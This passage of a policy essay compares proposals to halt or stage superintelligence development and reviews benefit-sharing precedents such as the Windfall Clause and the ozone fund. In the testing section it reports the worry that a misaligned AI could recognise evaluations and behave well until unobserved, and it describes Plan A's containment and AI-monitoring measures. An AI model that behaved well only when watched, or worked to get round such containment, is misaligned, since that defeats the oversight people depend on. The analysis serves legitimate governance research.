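| MIRI's draft | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Existing AI and smaller training runs | A council led by the US and China, with a technical body | The ability to develop superintelligence safely |
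| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Any model that poses an unacceptable risk | Other models, with audits of the large ones | A network of national AI safety institutes | Evidence that convinces the institutes |
| Plan A | Training beyond a ceiling that the US and China raise together | AI below the ceiling, in audited data centres | Each country for its own companies, with the other checking | Great confidence that AI systems share human aims, expected around 2040 |

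The Statement's signatories draw the line at superintelligence itself, which does not exist, so an inspector would struggle to tell when a company was about to cross it. MIRI's draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model, which inspectors can measure. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the draft would prohibit another training run of that size. MIRI's researchers set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵.

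Where the limit is set affects who will sign. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. A company that thinks superintelligence is far off, or impossible, would lose little by promising not to build it, but a lot under a limit that stopped it from training next year's model. A sceptic might therefore sign the Statement but refuse MIRI's draft, though only the draft sets a limit that inspectors can measure.

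The proposals also differ over what happens when nobody can tell whether a system is safe. Under MIRI's draft, large training runs stay illegal until someone finds a safe way to proceed. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, companies may train large models if they submit to audits, and governments pause a model once the institutes find its risk unacceptable. The proposal also calls for the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but it does not specify what happens if they are neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous. Builders and objectors would probably interpret this omission in opposite ways.

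Choosing who tests the models is just as delicate. China has no official AI safety institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work. Some tests need deep access to a model and security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on its own country's models, and other countries would then have to accept its results. A country with no institute would have to trust the governments whose companies it fears. Marta Ziosi and other researchers, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend regional institutes to help such countries.

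The Statement's requirement of strong public buy-in is the only condition in the four proposals that directly addresses objections based on principle or on who gains. It would let the public refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. But deciding whether the public has agreed would take something like a vote, so this part of the bargain leaves the decision for later.

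### How a pause lowers the danger

Gan's mathematical model of a race between AI powers shows why a halt between steps might help. At each moment the chance of catastrophe depends on the capability of the best system, F, the speed at which it is improving, F′, and the stock of safety knowledge, S:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of using a system of capability F, and k(F) × F′ is the added danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. During a pause F′ is zero, so the danger from training disappears. The danger from existing systems remains but shrinks as safety research adds to S. With Gan's numbers, a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36.

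In Gan's baseline, developing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months. That chance falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and fitted the model to them, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. The model also assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the increase in capability, which a racing company completes in about three months. If that is right, a pause just before that half would do far more good than an equally long pause at the start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise advises moving fast at first and pausing later.

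### An interim of tools

Much of the opposition to superintelligence leaves room for other AI. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the non-profit that released the Statement, the Future of Life Institute, looks forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance" built on AI tools. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that the Statement's preamble likewise expects tools to bring health and prosperity. It also reports that the organisers' poll found 64 per cent agreement with the Statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo.

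A natural compromise is to allow only narrow or tool-like AI for now. These systems do a particular job on request, such as designing a drug, and do not pursue their own aims over long periods. The builder keeps some of its income and its engineers, and can treat the restriction as a stage on the way to superintelligence. An objector can hope the restriction becomes permanent once people see how well they live with tools alone. As with the safety test, the two can agree because they expect different outcomes.

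The builder need not give up much in such a bargain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a pessimist, doubts that Plan A would work, because humans working with AI on making it safe would probably settle on wrong answers. But in remarks that Zvi quotes, he thinks the attempt could still be useful, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Plan A is meant to have the opposite result.

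Supporters of Plan A and Plan S could also agree on how to begin. Plan A pauses all new training runs while governments negotiate. According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the best versions of Plan S also start by halting progress at the frontier and resume after several years of planning. On this account, Plan S is better if the deal looks stable and training stronger systems early would do little for safety, and Plan A is better if the deal looks fragile and early training would help. Because these are partly questions of fact, negotiators could agree on the opening halt and make the next step depend on what they learn during it.

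The two readings are harder to reconcile if the interim strengthens one side. Plan A goes far beyond tools in its middle years. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and AI systems at the level of top human experts do most of the work. Companies also build a great many data centres. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who would rather close all the AI companies, objected to this build-up in particular, because he thought the research most likely to make AI safe needs hardly any computing power, while the research he fears needs a lot. For an objector like him, every new data centre during the interim worsens the default, because it makes superintelligence easier to build if the deal fails.

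Negotiators would also have to define what counts as a tool. A limit on training is easier to check than a limit on purpose, but a model within the training limit could eventually be more than a tool. MIRI's researchers expect better algorithms to make models trained at their limit more capable, perhaps much more. The draft therefore allows the technical body to change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change has effect for 30 days unless the council objects. This protects the objector, but a builder would have to invest under a limit that could tighten suddenly.

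People who object to superintelligence on principle could accept an interim period in which AI systems remain tools, since humans would still govern themselves, but they might not accept what comes next. In the plan that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes, once people are very certain that AI systems are fully aligned (that they reliably want what humans want), they give the systems final control over such things as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making day-to-day policy. These objectors reject that handover, and passing an alignment test would only bring it closer. They would have reason to sign an agreement only if they also had a say in whether the handover happens.

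### Finding a test that both sides trust

Nobody has a test like the one assumed in the worked example, which could lower the objector's estimate from 40 per cent to 5. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. A small change in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has accepted that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

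Kokotajlo raises the more worrying possibility that a capable AI system with the wrong aims might realise that people are testing it and behave well until it no longer needs to. A pass would then be weak evidence of safety, because the most dangerous systems would pass too. An objector who takes this seriously could reasonably stay near 40 per cent.

One reply is to test for something narrower. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers and working backwards to a practical test. His example is a randomised trial of whether an AI system helps people without expertise to create a biological weapon. Such a trial could settle an argument about weapons, because almost everybody would find a negative result reassuring and a positive one alarming. An objector would learn little from it about whether humans could keep control of a superintelligence.

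Another reply is to put the burden of proof on companies by requiring a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the risk is below a stated level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, has set a goal that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. But a company with the first superintelligence would have no operating record to draw on, whereas reactor engineers can study parts that have run for decades and know most of the ways in which they fail.

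Plan A avoids part of the problem by testing the containment before trusting the system. Once AI systems match top human experts, companies keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, and teams of people and AI systems keep trying to break the defences. An objector might believe the results, because inspectors can examine locks and cables more easily than an AI's motives. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of this would hold a superintelligence. The plan relies on the contained systems to find a better method, ideally a new kind of AI whose properties people can prove mathematically.

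Staging is therefore most convincing for the early steps. Builders and objectors could plausibly agree on tests for a system that people can still contain, and learn from the results. At the last step, the available tests are least informative and a mistake would do the most harm. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted Plan A, ten times the risk that remained for the objector in the worked example. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, but an objector whose alternative is never to build need not agree.

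### Going back after a stage

A review before the next step is useful only if stopping is still possible. After each permitted stage, researchers remember what they learned, people may have copied the finished models, and there are more chips. Kokotajlo estimates that if an agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

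This changes the objector's estimate of the risk. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that the permitted stage will let the builder go on to superintelligence whatever the test shows. The risk under the clause is then 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 1.5, or about 13 per cent. That is still much less than 40 per cent, but nearly nine times the 1.5 per cent the objector would face if the test were sure to bind the builder.

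Plan A proposes making the new computing power easy to destroy. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Kyle Corbitt, another commentator Zvi quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially when Canada would be chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, argues for the build-up only if the destruction would work reliably, inspectors could verify what the data centres do, and training stronger systems quickly has large advantages.

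Plan A would keep the finished models private but require companies to publish how they train them, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods and hidden biases. But once a method is published, it cannot be made secret again if it turns out to be dangerous. The reader who wanted to close the AI companies would restrict what researchers may publish, as the United States has done with military radar. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both concerns are probably valid, so an objector has to choose between understanding a stage of development better and being able to reverse it.

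MIRI's draft deals with the difficulty by aiming to halt progress sooner, before any AI system can automate AI research, because the step from there to superintelligence might take only months. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other means of building superintelligence. The builder gives up more than it would under Plan A, since it never gets the profitable systems of that plan's middle years.

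### Conditions that nobody can meet

Builders have the opposite worry, that an objector could agree to superintelligence in principle and then insist on a condition that no system will ever meet. Builders have some reason to suspect this of the Statement, since one of its signatories, writing in Asia Times, described it as "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and distinguished it from a temporary pause. Scientists are also far from consensus. In a 2023 survey cited in MIRI's paper, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that can outperform humans at everything. A builder that saw only a 10 per cent chance of ever meeting the condition would lose 90 of its 100 units in expectation by accepting it.

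The objector can answer that a demanding condition can be honest. If nobody can find a way to make superintelligence safe, a good test ought to stop it, and the builder's estimate of 95 per cent was wrong. But there must be some possible evidence that would satisfy the objector. The builder can ask for the agreement to specify that evidence at the start, along with who will examine it and how many of them must be satisfied. "Broad scientific consensus" could become the agreement of three quarters of a panel that both sides appoint. An objector that rejects every such test is asking for a ban, and should bargain for one openly.

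A fixed end date would reassure the builder more, but the halt would then end whether or not the test had been passed. Plan A gives 2040 only as an expected date. Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment, and Astral Codex Ten would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it. As a compromise, the objector could pay the builder for each year the halt continues past an agreed date. This would make stalling expensive, but an objector that still saw a grave danger would pay.

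The builder's loss also depends on what it is allowed to do in the meantime. If a builder valued the permitted stage at 60 and superintelligence at 100, it would lose at most 40, even if no system ever passed. Plan A offers builders a lot during the permitted stage, including an economy that grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s. Even so, Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will strongly oppose it, because it would take away the power they stand to gain if they keep racing.

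### Paying the pessimist in advance

The parties might also try to settle their disagreement about the danger with a bet. An ordinary bet would not work, because a pessimist who was right would not be alive to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, solved this problem by paying the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

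With the estimates in the worked example, a builder could pay the objector 100 now in return for 150 later if there is no catastrophe. The builder, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, expects to get 147 back. The objector, who puts it at 40 per cent, expects to repay 90. Leaving interest aside, both expect to gain without having to agree on the risk.

This bet is a loan, and Yudkowsky's repayment amounts to interest of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Anyone who can borrow at a lower rate, as many governments can, has no need of the bet, because an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. The lender must also trust the borrower to repay. Requiring collateral would defeat the purpose, because a pessimist gains nothing from money that it must lock away until after the date it fears. Caplan could afford to lose $100, but if a government owed trillions to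 a company that superintelligence had already made rich, voters would have good reason to demand that the government refuse to pay.

The bet also doesn't make anyone safer. By its own estimate, the objector gains 10 for every 100 it receives, but the 40 per cent danger gives it an expected loss of 80. To make up that loss, it would have to take 800 from a builder whose whole gain from building is 100, and promise to repay 1,200. It would also have to find 800 worth of things to enjoy before the catastrophe it fears.

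## Benefit sharing and payments to objecting nations

An objecting nation is more likely to ask for something it can keep than for a loan it must repay if the world survives. Most proposals for what to give it are called benefit sharing, which means giving other countries access to AI systems, computing power or income from AI.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, sorts the motives for benefit sharing into three groups. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. The leading AI states want allies, customers and support for their preferred safety rules. The three groups leave out compensation for living with a danger that someone else creates, which many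 objectors have good reason to demand.

### Three reasons to pay

One reason to share the benefits is fairness. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They compare two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London, kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo let its competitors use the three-point seat belt, invented in 1959, without paying royalties.

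Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base the claim to benefit on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the knowledge built up by earlier generations, and injustice in the world economy. They concede that the human rights argument weakens once people's basic needs are met. They also separate the claim from any right to decide how a technology is governed. On their view, a country could be owed a share whether it supported or opposed superintelligence, so accepting the share should not count as consent.

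A payment for restraint goes to a country that gives something up, such as one that could train powerful models itself but agrees not to. The payment has to cover what the country loses by complying, and it should stop if the country breaks the rules.

A payment for risk goes to the countries that a project endangers, including those with no AI industry to restrain. Each would want at least the minimum it would accept for bearing the danger, not just what it would pay to avoid it. The builder owes this money before the danger begins and receives only consent in return.

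| | Who receives it | How much | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Everyone, with the poorest first | Depends on need or on a fair share of the gains | None |
| Restraint | States that could build, or help others to build | At least what compliance costs them | Continued compliance |
| Risk | Everyone exposed to the danger | At least what they demand for accepting it | Consent |

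A fund can have enough money and still fail if its payments don't reflect these differences. Suppose a builder sets aside 60 units for three countries. The first is poor, has no AI companies and is not very worried. The second is a rival that would have made 30 from its own AI programme, which the deal forbids. The third is a worried neighbour that has no programme but would want 20 to accept the danger. If the builder gives each country 20, the rival refuses and the neighbour has no reason to prefer the deal. The builder could win over both by paying the rival 32 and the neighbour 22, but that would leave only 6 for the poor country, which has the strongest claim to the money on grounds of fairness.

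### Forms of payment

The form of compensation matters as well as its value. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns. A government could also offer protection.

| | Cost to the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The full amount | Future payments only | Only through what the recipient buys |
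| Shares | Part of any future profit | Difficult, unless the terms allow it | No, unless they carry control |
| Computing power | High while chips are scarce | Yes for rented computing, hardly for chips delivered | Yes, more than any other form |
| Access to models | Low for each extra user | Yes for online access, no for published models | Some, through misuse |
| Security guarantees | Little until someone attacks | Yes, perhaps when the recipient needs them most | Only if they include technology |

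A country may prefer cash to goods of the same value because it can spend cash on anything. But that includes chips, so a deal meant to limit who can build powerful AI would have to limit chip purchases separately.

In a shorter version of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention a proposed "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The scheme suits a country that objects because others will collect the profits from AI, since its payments would grow with those profits.

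Shares are a poor way to pay someone who fears a catastrophe. Suppose a share will pay 100 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. Using the earlier estimates of the danger, 2 per cent for the builder and 40 per cent for the objector, the builder expects to pay 98 and the objector expects to receive 60. Ignoring interest, 60 in cash today would be worth as much to the objector and would cost the builder 38 less. Shares also give the objecting country a financial reason to want the project to go ahead. A builder would welcome that, but citizens who object on principle might call it a bribe.

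Computing power is the most flexible of the resources and the hardest to share safely. A developer can use it to train a new model or run an existing one. It is also expensive. The computing power for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, and Google spent $191 million on computing for Gemini Ultra. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could subsidise rented computing, or pool computers and grant access to them, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. A supplier can cut off rented computing but can't easily recover chips it has shipped.

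Computing power is of limited use without people who know how to use it, and many of them leave the country where they trained. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India reportedly stayed there. Computing power alone might therefore be poor compensation, because it could be worth much less to the recipient than it costs the giver.

Access to models, by contrast, costs little to extend to one more user and may mean a lot to a poor country. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Even a free subscription would not reach everyone, because about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023.

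The value of access to an objecting country also depends on what it could get without a deal. ChatGPT and its main competitors were already available in most countries by early 2025, and their makers want more customers. A country has no reason to make concessions for a service that a company is already trying to sell it. An offer of access would have to include something the market does not provide, such as a model adapted to local languages, a guaranteed amount of computing power to run it, or a system that the developer would otherwise keep to itself.

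Security guarantees could matter most to a state that fears a rival's superintelligence more than it wants the income. A government might promise to defend another country or not to use AI against it. It could back up the promise by sharing defensive technology. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI systems that protect computer networks or detect new diseases, since a successful attack or an epidemic in one country can spread to others. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. But software that finds weaknesses in a network to repair them can also help an attacker find them.

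### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Some of these payments share only benefits, making a country better off without changing what it can do to the giver or stop the giver from doing. Others share power, because the recipient gains an ability it can use without the giver's permission. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the recipient would still have if the giver changed its mind. A country that uses a model through the internet would be left with nothing, but one with its own copy and enough chips to run it would keep almost everything.

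The same form of payment can transfer money alone or power as well. A share in an AI company may carry only a dividend, or it may also carry a vote on what the company builds. Money can itself become power if there is enough of it and the giver cannot take it back.

Builders will usually prefer to share benefits rather than power, because they can stop sharing if the other side cheats and because they stay ahead. Benefits may not be enough for a state that has to give up a serious AI programme. Without the programme, it depends on the builder for the promised dividend, access and protection, and a builder with superintelligence could withdraw all three. Whether the builder would keep its promises is a separate problem, but a state that doubts them will ask for power as part of its compensation.

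Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology brings a lagging state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe worries that a recipient might take its computing power and models and then leave the agreement. He wants benefit sharing that empowers the recipients and still works if they defect. Those aims conflict, because anything that makes a country less dependent on the agreement also makes it easier for that country to leave. Giving recipients a say in joint decisions may be the best compromise, because they lose that say if they leave.

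### Access in return for restraint

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published in July 2024, proposed that states accept restrictions on AI in return for a share of its benefits. He modelled it loosely on Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems, sharing the benefits of safe ones, and stopping non-members from undercutting the arrangement. O'Keefe says explicitly that the shared benefits compensate states for regulating AI and not spreading dangerous systems.

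Countries could choose their payment, including cheaper access to models, help adapting them, computing power reserved for running them, training or cash. O'Keefe thinks the likely recipients should lead in deciding what would attract them, because some countries in the Global South feel that similar programmes, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, have fallen short. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the most advanced chips and software. This threat was plausible because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

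*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and other researchers, proposes a stricter plan and is among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review. An international organisation would certify whole countries instead of individual companies. Participating states would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made using those countries' AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) adds practical help for countries that want to meet the standards but lack the means.

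These plans do not clearly distinguish payments from penalties. A country that receives chips it could not otherwise have bought has been compensated. But if a country could buy chips freely last year and now needs a certificate, it may sign the agreement and still be worse off than before, because the certificate requirement is not compensation, though it might be good policy.

No government has set up either scheme. The Biden administration came closest in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups and limited most countries' access to advanced chips, but placed almost no limits on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May and has since preferred deals with individual countries. In July the think tank CNAS (2025) advised it to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure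 data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power. Trump's refusal to allow American data centres abroad now puts even that kind of sharing in doubt.

### Sharing the profits

The best-known plan for sharing income comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. It recommended that companies sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits, because the promise costs little while the profits are still unlikely.

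The formula works like an income tax, except that the brackets depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent, or $24.12 billion, on the next $2.412 trillion, up to 1 per cent of gross world product. It owes 20 per cent, or $464 billion, on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each for the year.

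O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of ever earning that much, they put the expected cost of the promise in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor had given in cash in 2015. They thought US company law would allow the promise, since courts judge a company's decision by what it could expect at the time. They conceded that a tax might be better overall, but a tax needs a political majority, and most taxes are spent at home.

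The Windfall Clause is a fairness payment. It requires nothing of the people who receive the money and doesn't restrict what the company builds. An objector could not use it to bargain over safety unless the company also accepted limits. It may still affect how companies behave, because a company has less to fear from losing a race if the winner shares the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which companies gain by joining in a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to leave, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

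Profit is also an awkward measure of what a company owes. A company that spends its income on expansion can report little profit while its systems become more powerful, and the profits of an AI boom may go to the firms that make the chips. No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which left the non-profit with about 26 per cent of the company.

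In January 2026 William MacAskill proposed shares in a single international project. His Forethought draft, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, takes Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, as its model. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they would fund the development of AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and later superintelligence. MacAskill describes the draft as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

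The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project's equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to investors. The last 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission and have not attacked a member. Half of this share would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. Countries in good standing could also buy access to models that the project had released and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would be shut out of all trade related to AI.

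Suppose the project pays out $1 trillion in a year and 180 countries with seven billion people are in good standing. Each country would receive about $278 million plus $7 per inhabitant. That comes to about $63 per person in a country of five million and about $7 per person in a country of 1.4 billion. The American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, though the founders, unlike the countries in good standing, would have paid for their equity.

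The draft shares power mainly among the founders. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and if the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted models. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, and the founders together have 67 per cent. One of those decisions is whether a country is in good standing, so a small country could lose its dividend in a vote it could not influence.

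Countries in good standing are paid for restraint but get nothing extra for the risk. The project would go ahead whatever they decided, so a country that thinks superintelligence will kill everyone faces the same danger whether or not it takes the dividend. MacAskill admits that the membership is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to prevent a single country from controlling this kind of AI. That makes it an improvement for objectors only if they would otherwise face an American project with no partners.

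### Dependence on two suppliers

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) question whether strategic sharing is better than nothing. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, they argue that it will probably strengthen the hold of the United States and China. A country that receives AI from one of them must choose its supplier, adapt its public services to foreign systems and then worry about losing access to those systems. They also doubt the record of benefit sharing in other fields. For example, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually failed to get the resulting pandemic products in return.

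Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier might require the recipient to use its cloud services or forbid it to develop a competing model. The supplier might also withdraw the benefits after the recipient has planned around them, leaving it worse off than if it had never received any. This dependence gives an AI state that wants influence abroad another reason to share benefits.

Supporters can reply that most countries will depend on foreign AI with or without a deal, since few can afford to develop the leading models themselves. Sharing that includes training, data and computing power could make them less dependent. Rivalry between the United States and China also helps these countries, because a government that can turn to China may get better terms from the United States. China has made shared benefits a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2024 the United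 States and its partners pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries.

A serious agreement to restrain AI would probably need both the United States and China. Once the two coordinate what they sell and to whom, other countries can no longer play one against the other. The countries with the most to lose from such an agreement should therefore bargain before it is signed, preferably together. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, whose huge market AI companies want, could lead the way by demanding access to advanced systems and the means to develop its own. That might work for India, but a small country without such a market would need to join a group or have something else that those building superintelligence could not do without.

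### The fund behind the ozone treaty

Governments have paid reluctant countries to accept a restriction before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of which were used in refrigerators. China and India, where few people owned a refrigerator, stayed out at first. They had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay to replace a cheap chemical with an expensive one. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

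Richer countries pay into the Multilateral Fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues, and seven of them share control of its executive committee with seven developing countries. The three-year funding rounds before 2024 averaged about $500 million, according to the environmental group IGSD (2023). Refindustry reported that the round agreed in October 2023 was about $1 billion. The fund has given $4.5 billion to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, or about $425,000 per project, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

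Under the treaty, the fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing the same thing without the banned chemical. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment and will spend $200,000 more on chemicals during the switch, but will save $100,000 on electricity. Its incremental cost is $1.1 million. Negotiators agreed on a list of eligible costs, including retraining, patents and the early closure of a plant. The fund's committee later refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995, so that nobody could profit by opening a new one and asking for money to convert it.

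Countries mostly did what they were paid to do. Elizabeth Maruma Mrema of the UN Environment Programme puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99 per cent, according to CSR Egypt. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) acknowledges that developing countries are also ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced the most damaging ones. The agency, a campaigning group, is concerned that reported production of HCFCs has exceeded consumption every year since 2014, and that the fund has spent less than its budget allows.

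IGSD gives the fund much of the credit for the treaty's success, but other factors also helped. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and industry found substitutes that worked. Without them, the fund would have been asking people to give up refrigeration, and $425,000 per project would have been little compensation.

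### The oil that Ecuador offered to leave in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave some 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves, under the Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return he asked other countries for $3.6 billion over 13 years, roughly half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The plan became known as Yasuní-ITT, after the initials of the three oilfields.

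The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund in 2010, and contributors were promised certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador drilled. Correa ended the offer in August 2013. He said the fund had received only $13.3 million, less than 0.4 per cent of what he had sought, with about $116 million more in pledges. Oil production began in 2016. In 2023 about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop it, with no foreign payment on offer. The government has been slow to close the wells.

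The ozone fund has paid out more than Ecuador asked for, though over a much longer period, so the price does not explain the failure. A bigger problem was that no particular country had to pay. Everyone would have benefited from a preserved forest and lower emissions, so every government had reason to let the others contribute. Germany, which Ecuador had hoped would be one of the largest donors, decided against paying into the fund. Its development minister, Dirk Niebel, feared setting a precedent for other countries with oil under their forests.

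Ecuador's commitment was also harder to keep than a factory's. A factory that has switched chemicals has little reason to switch back, but the next government can still drill for oil left in the ground, and a higher oil price makes drilling more tempting. The certificates provided for a refund if Ecuador drilled, but they could not protect the forest. The ozone fund paid factory owners to make refrigerators by another method, but Ecuador had no other oilfield to replace the one it would leave alone, so it asked for part of the revenue it was giving up.

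### Which precedent fits superintelligence

For most countries, joining an agreement to limit AI would resemble joining the ozone treaty. They are not about to build superintelligence, and they could go on using less powerful AI in hospitals and offices. Their extra costs would come from inspections, secure data centres and perhaps slower or more expensive AI services. Negotiators could list these costs and arrange to reimburse them as they arose. A cut-off date would keep anyone from buying chips just to be paid for switching them off. The countries that control the chip supply could also put economic pressure on those that stayed out, as the ozone treaty's members did by restricting trade with non-members.

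Paying a leading builder to stop would be more like paying Ecuador to leave the oil under the park untouched. The builder wants superintelligence itself, and a less powerful system is only a partial substitute. A later government or chief executive could also resume the research, just as a later government could drill for the oil. Everyone who fears the project would benefit if it stopped, but each would prefer someone else to pay. A fixed scale of contributions could address that problem, but the sums would be much larger. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At 5 per cent interest, leaving equipment worth that much idle for a year would cost $50 billion, a hundred times the average three-year round of the ozone fund before 2024. That figure excludes the profits the builder had hoped to make.

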